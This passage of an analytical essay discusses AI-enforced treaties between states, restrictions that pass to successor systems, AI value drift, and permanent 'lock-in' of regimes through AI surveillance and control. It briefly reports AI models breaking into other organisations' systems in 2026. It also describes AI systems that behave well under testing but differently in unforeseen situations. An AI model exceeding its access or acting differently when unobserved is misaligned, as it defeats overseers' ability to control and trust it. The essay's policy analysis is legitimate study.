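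The right to inspect is itself a promise that the strong party might break. Expelling inspectors would at least warn the others, but the warning would help only if they could still respond. Verification is therefore most useful while power remains fairly balanced, which is also when states can most easily build the other enforcement devices.

### The successor problem

Even if a leading state proves that all its current AI systems are safe for its rivals, it may use them to build new ones that are not. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help develop a successor unless the successor had the same restrictions, including the rule about successors. The restrictions would then pass from one generation to the next.

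Small failures would add up. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the restrictions on intact, the restrictions would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. At 99%, the chance would be about 90%. AI research that produced several generations a year could reach ten quickly. The system would also have to recognise when it was helping to build a successor. It might refuse to train an unrestricted model but help design a faster chip or a better training method that engineers could use to build one.

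If AI did most of the research, though, a state that had to work without its best systems would make much slower progress, and its rivals might have time to notice the project and respond. Even imperfect restrictions on successors could therefore be useful, provided the state had not kept an unrestricted copy of an earlier system.

The restrictions could also prevent developers from correcting mistakes, which would make bad rules permanent. Researchers usually want to be able to change an AI's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong. A compromise would be to allow changes that both sides approve, but the strong party could then pressure the weak party to approve them.

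### How reliable an enforcer has to be

The case for AI enforcement doesn't require a perfect enforcer, because a state might accept an unreliable one if war would be worse. In the earlier five-period example, the declining state expected 250 from an even split and 240 from war. If an enforcer failed after the first period, the state would get only 60, with 50 from that period and 10 from later bargaining. It should accept the deal only if it thinks the enforcer is at least 95% likely to hold. If war would reduce each side's payoff by 50 instead of 10, a 75% chance would be enough.

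AI systems have some advantages as enforcers. Engineers can test the same system in thousands of simulated crises, and each side can examine an identical copy. An AI could also inspect secret facilities and report only whether a state had broken the rules, so governments might accept checks that they would never allow foreign inspectors to make. Forethought is fairly unsure whether states could enforce a large sharing deal, but more hopeful than not. It also recognises that leaders may find these methods too strange and untested to trust.

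The 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems support this caution. The developers wanted their models to stay within limits and knew far more about them than a foreign government would. These models were not designed to enforce treaties, and later ones may be much more reliable. But it is hard to see how a state could now be 95% confident in an AI that controlled weapons, especially if a rival had helped to build it.

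The simpler proposals require less confidence. If a host country seized American chips by mistake, it could give them back, and if a monitoring device failed, inspectors could replace it. States could try such measures on a small scale while mistakes can still be corrected, and learn from early failures before they put an AI in charge of anything they could not take back.

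## When a settlement or a dominant position becomes permanent

Lock-in means that a distribution of power, or a set of rules or values, becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. An enforcer that nobody could switch off would let a weak party rely on a promise for as long as the enforcer lasted, but it would also hold both sides to the terms even if those terms later proved unjust or foolish.

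Power, rules and values can become permanent separately. A ruler might stay in office for centuries and keep changing the laws. A democracy might have a constitution that nobody could suspend, even if voters often changed the government. A religion's values might outlast every ruler and law that once supported them. The weak party in a sharing deal wants permanent rules that guarantee its share, but fears a permanent ruler who can ignore those rules.

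In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the future locks in when its long-run outcome was uncertain and then far fewer outcomes remain likely. Suppose the United States and China have an even chance of setting the world's rules for the next thousand years, and a year later the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of one of them. Something has locked in during that year, even if nobody has signed a permanent law.

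Will MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a situation that nobody has the power to leave. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that powerful people may be able to change society but never want to. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have gone another way but last for much of civilisation's future. A weak party would gain little from knowing that a dominant ruler could still choose to share if the ruler never did.

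### How regimes end, and what AI could change

Governments have fallen for several reasons, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove each of these reasons once it can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person. They do not claim that anyone will use AI this way.

Rulers die, and their successors often have different goals, but AI systems don't age, and copies stored in many places would survive a local disaster. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. This would work only if the copies cooperated, and Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human mind might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict.

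The death of dictators may also matter less than it seems. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule for only about four more years if nobody aged, although Bryan Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

Even loyal officials can drift from a regime's original aims. A regime could store those aims in an AI judge and restart the original copy whenever a hard case came up. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. AI systems doing everyday work would have to learn, which might change their aims, so the regime would reset them often and have less experienced copies supervise them. It could also let several copies vote. If each of five copies had a 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority had drifted would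 be about one in 100,000. This assumes that the copies drift independently. Voting would not reveal a flaw that they all inherited from their training.

The regime might also choose what later generations want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose designers choose their preferences, and thinks parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would then need little surveillance, because the population would sincerely support him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that believers might alter their own minds to make it almost impossible to lose their faith.

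Revolts usually need soldiers or police to join in or stand aside, and machines could replace both. A regime that still feared its people could have AI watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, one such system for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world output. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, so ten years later the bill might be between about $2 trillion and $120 trillion. They think a dominant regime could manage with much less, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space.

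Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. To rule out this kind of defeat, Finnveden and colleagues have to assume that one institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which is the most demanding assumption in their argument. MacAskill describes another route to permanence, in which defence becomes so much easier than attack that nobody can conquer anyone. Several powers could then survive, but each might never gain more than it held at the start.

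New technology has also upset old orders. Farming favoured more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such disruption would end if researchers discovered nearly everything there was to discover, or if a dominant regime stopped them from looking.

### Becoming permanent by degrees

A government doesn't need all of this technology on the day it takes power. MacAskill suggests that leaders who could secure their rule for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

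Suppose a government has a 90% chance of surviving its first stage, which lasts ten years, and each later stage is twice as long as the one before. The table compares a government whose risk of falling stays the same every year with two that use each stage to prepare for the next.

| Years since taking power | Chance of survival if the yearly risk never falls | If every stage carries a 10% risk | If the risk halves with each stage |
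|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 73% | 81% | 86% |
| 310 | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 10,230 | practically none | 35% | 81% |

A government whose risk of falling stayed at 10% per stage would still have about a one in three chance of lasting ten thousand years. The weak party's last chance to resist could therefore come while the strong party's position still looked temporary. MacAskill expects governments to have good reasons for the early steps, since widespread surveillance could help prevent attacks with new biological weapons as well as revolts.

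Resources can also turn a short lead into a lasting one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Russia, which expanded its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. The state has since collapsed twice, but Russia is still powerful largely because of that land. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could similarly make its lead last by seizing resources in space, without attacking anyone.

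### The durability dilemma

A reliable promise has to hold even if the party that made it changes its mind, but people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could enforce a treaty indefinitely, "even if both parties came to regret" it. The terms would also keep reflecting who had power when the parties agreed to them, even after everyone had changed.

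The US Constitution used limits on its own amendment to protect both small states from large ones and slave traders from Congress. In 1787 the small states won equal votes in the Senate, and no amendment can take a state's equal vote away without its consent. Virginia then had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. The promise still holds now that California has more than 65 times as many as Wyoming. The delegates also agreed, without giving enslaved people any say, that Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808 and that no amendment could change this until then.

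Permanent enforcement could still be worth having. MacAskill thinks two countries would probably both want some AI-enforced treaties, because the treaties would help them avoid losses from conflict, and he adds that such treaties need not last forever. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues say that people who want to preserve democracy or basic rights in the long run may need some stability to stop others from permanently abolishing them.

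One proposal is to make institutions stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as elections or moral reflection. The method of changing the rules would then be permanent, but most of the rules could still change. This method helps a weak party only if that party has enough votes to influence the result and the strong party can't decide who counts them.

### Sign now or wait

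People may bind themselves before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought gives the example of 1990s Russia, where the government gave citizens vouchers for a share of national wealth. Many people sold theirs for trivial sums because they were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Claims on the wealth that AI might create would be even harder to value. Delaying a permanent settlement would also give governments time to discover moral mistakes that they would otherwise write into it.

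But waiting can remove the reason to make a deal. A state that is certain to win gains nothing by insuring itself against defeat, as the earlier calculations about sharing showed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same argument about politics within a country. Almost all Americans might now support rules to stop a tiny group from taking complete control of the government. Once it is clearer who could gain that control, the likely winners will have reason to block the rules. Better AI advice may not help, since the winners would control the AI.

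Whether the weak party should sign now or wait depends on which risk is larger. Suppose a good settlement is worth 50 to it, but an early one has a 20% chance of resting on a serious mistake and being worth nothing. Signing now is then worth 40 on average. If waiting would reveal every mistake, the weak party should wait only if the chance of a rival becoming dominant in the meantime is below 20%. If waiting would reveal only half of the mistakes, the limit falls to about 11%.

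One way to gain time is to postpone an irreversible act instead of postponing the agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a temporary ban on sending probes to settle other star systems, so that people can first decide how to govern those systems. The ban would need very good enforcement. The minimum energy needed to send out ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun produces in a minute. Hardly anything could catch the probes once they had left, so inspectors would have to stop them from being launched.

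Forethought leans towards allowing some early deals, especially between great powers, with safeguards because mistakes could do so much harm. The argument for signing early seems stronger for basic protections than for an exact division of resources. Governments already know they don't want to be conquered or permanently excluded from decisions, but they know much less about how they would use something as large as half a galaxy.

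### Agreements that can be reopened

Most compromises try to keep an agreement firm for a while and then let the parties correct it, but each gives the stronger party a chance to change or escape the terms.

An expiry date is the simplest way to keep a settlement from becoming permanent. The US Constitution's protection for the slave trade had one, and Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. But the side that had gained from the protection could not stop Congress from acting when the protection ended. If a sharing deal expired after one state had become dominant, that state could stop sharing.

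A known end date can also weaken the agreement before that date arrives. In the last round of the repeated game described earlier, a party has no future punishment to fear, so it defects. Both sides can foresee this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The parties could avoid this by extending the agreement a little every year, so that no round was certain to be the last, but extensions would not help once a single defection could be decisive.

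Under a review clause, the old terms usually continue unless the parties agree to change them, which is better for the weak party than automatic expiry. The Antarctic Treaty's review clause also allowed any member to give notice to leave if a change approved by a review conference had not taken effect within two years. In an AI agreement, the strong party could use a similar right to make the others choose between worse terms and none.

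However, the stronger side does not always gain at renewal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, had a first term of 25 years. When its members met in 1995 to decide how long to extend it, the United States and the other nuclear powers wanted to make it permanent, while Indonesia and ten other countries proposed renewing it for 25 years at a time. Regular renewals would have let countries without nuclear weapons keep pressing the nuclear powers to fulfill their promise to disarm, which had no deadline. The members made the treaty permanent. Expiry can therefore help weaker countries while stronger ones still want something from them, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to take everything it wanted.

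Voiding rules would cancel an agreement that was badly misjudged from the start. Courts already release people from some contracts signed under duress or by mistake. Forethought suggests wider rules, under which the parties could name a future AI model to decide whether their deal was poorly conceived. The model would have to separate a real mistake from ordinary regret, since anyone who insures a house that never burns down could later wish they had kept the money. A state that won the AI race would have the same regret on a much larger scale, and could pay for the best arguments. Even if the model wrongly cancelled a sound agreement only 5% of the time, a state that could ask once a year would have about a 40% chance of escaping within ten years. The parties could limit the number of requests, or let only the weaker side make them, but someone would still have to enforce the judgment.

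Caps limit how much anyone can pledge. Forethought's example is a rule that no one may stake more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. This would work fairly well for individuals under a functioning legal system, since even a terrible decision would leave them with 90%. Between great powers, the same cap would leave 90% of the resources for the winner, so the states would still have almost as much reason to race. The winner might also take the protected 10%.

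### Would anything really last?

Some people who take lock-in seriously are unsure about it. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, calls it one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could shape the very long-run future, and admits that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is not confident that the necessary technologies will arrive, but he thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have extremely persistent effects.

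Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI system could behave well until it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. They propose extra supervision for unprecedented situations and tools for reading a system's internal workings, but such tools may not become good enough. They are confident that a regime could preserve information and that a dominant one could defend itself. They are less sure that AI systems' aims could be kept stable, and accept that they can't rule out every source of drift.

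A frightened regime could reduce drift by banning philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress. Any rival that kept improving could then easily defeat it, so the strategy would be safe only if the regime controlled the whole world. The regime might also rely on older AI with more stable aims, but it would then have to stop everyone else from building anything better. A single mistake could end its advantage. Of a dominant regime's defences, Finnveden and colleagues worry most about cybersecurity, since one successful attack could do more damage in a highly centralised world than in a divided one.

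Divisions among the rulers are another weakness. Like the growing bloc in the earlier example, a coalition that has defeated its rivals may turn on some of its own members, and its factions may give their AI systems different instructions.

These are good reasons to doubt that a regime could last for millions of years. For the people living under it, though, two centuries would be as bad as forever. The same failures could undo a fair settlement, perhaps more easily, because a dominant ruler would work hard to repair the systems that kept him in power but would have much less reason to repair the ones that forced him to share.
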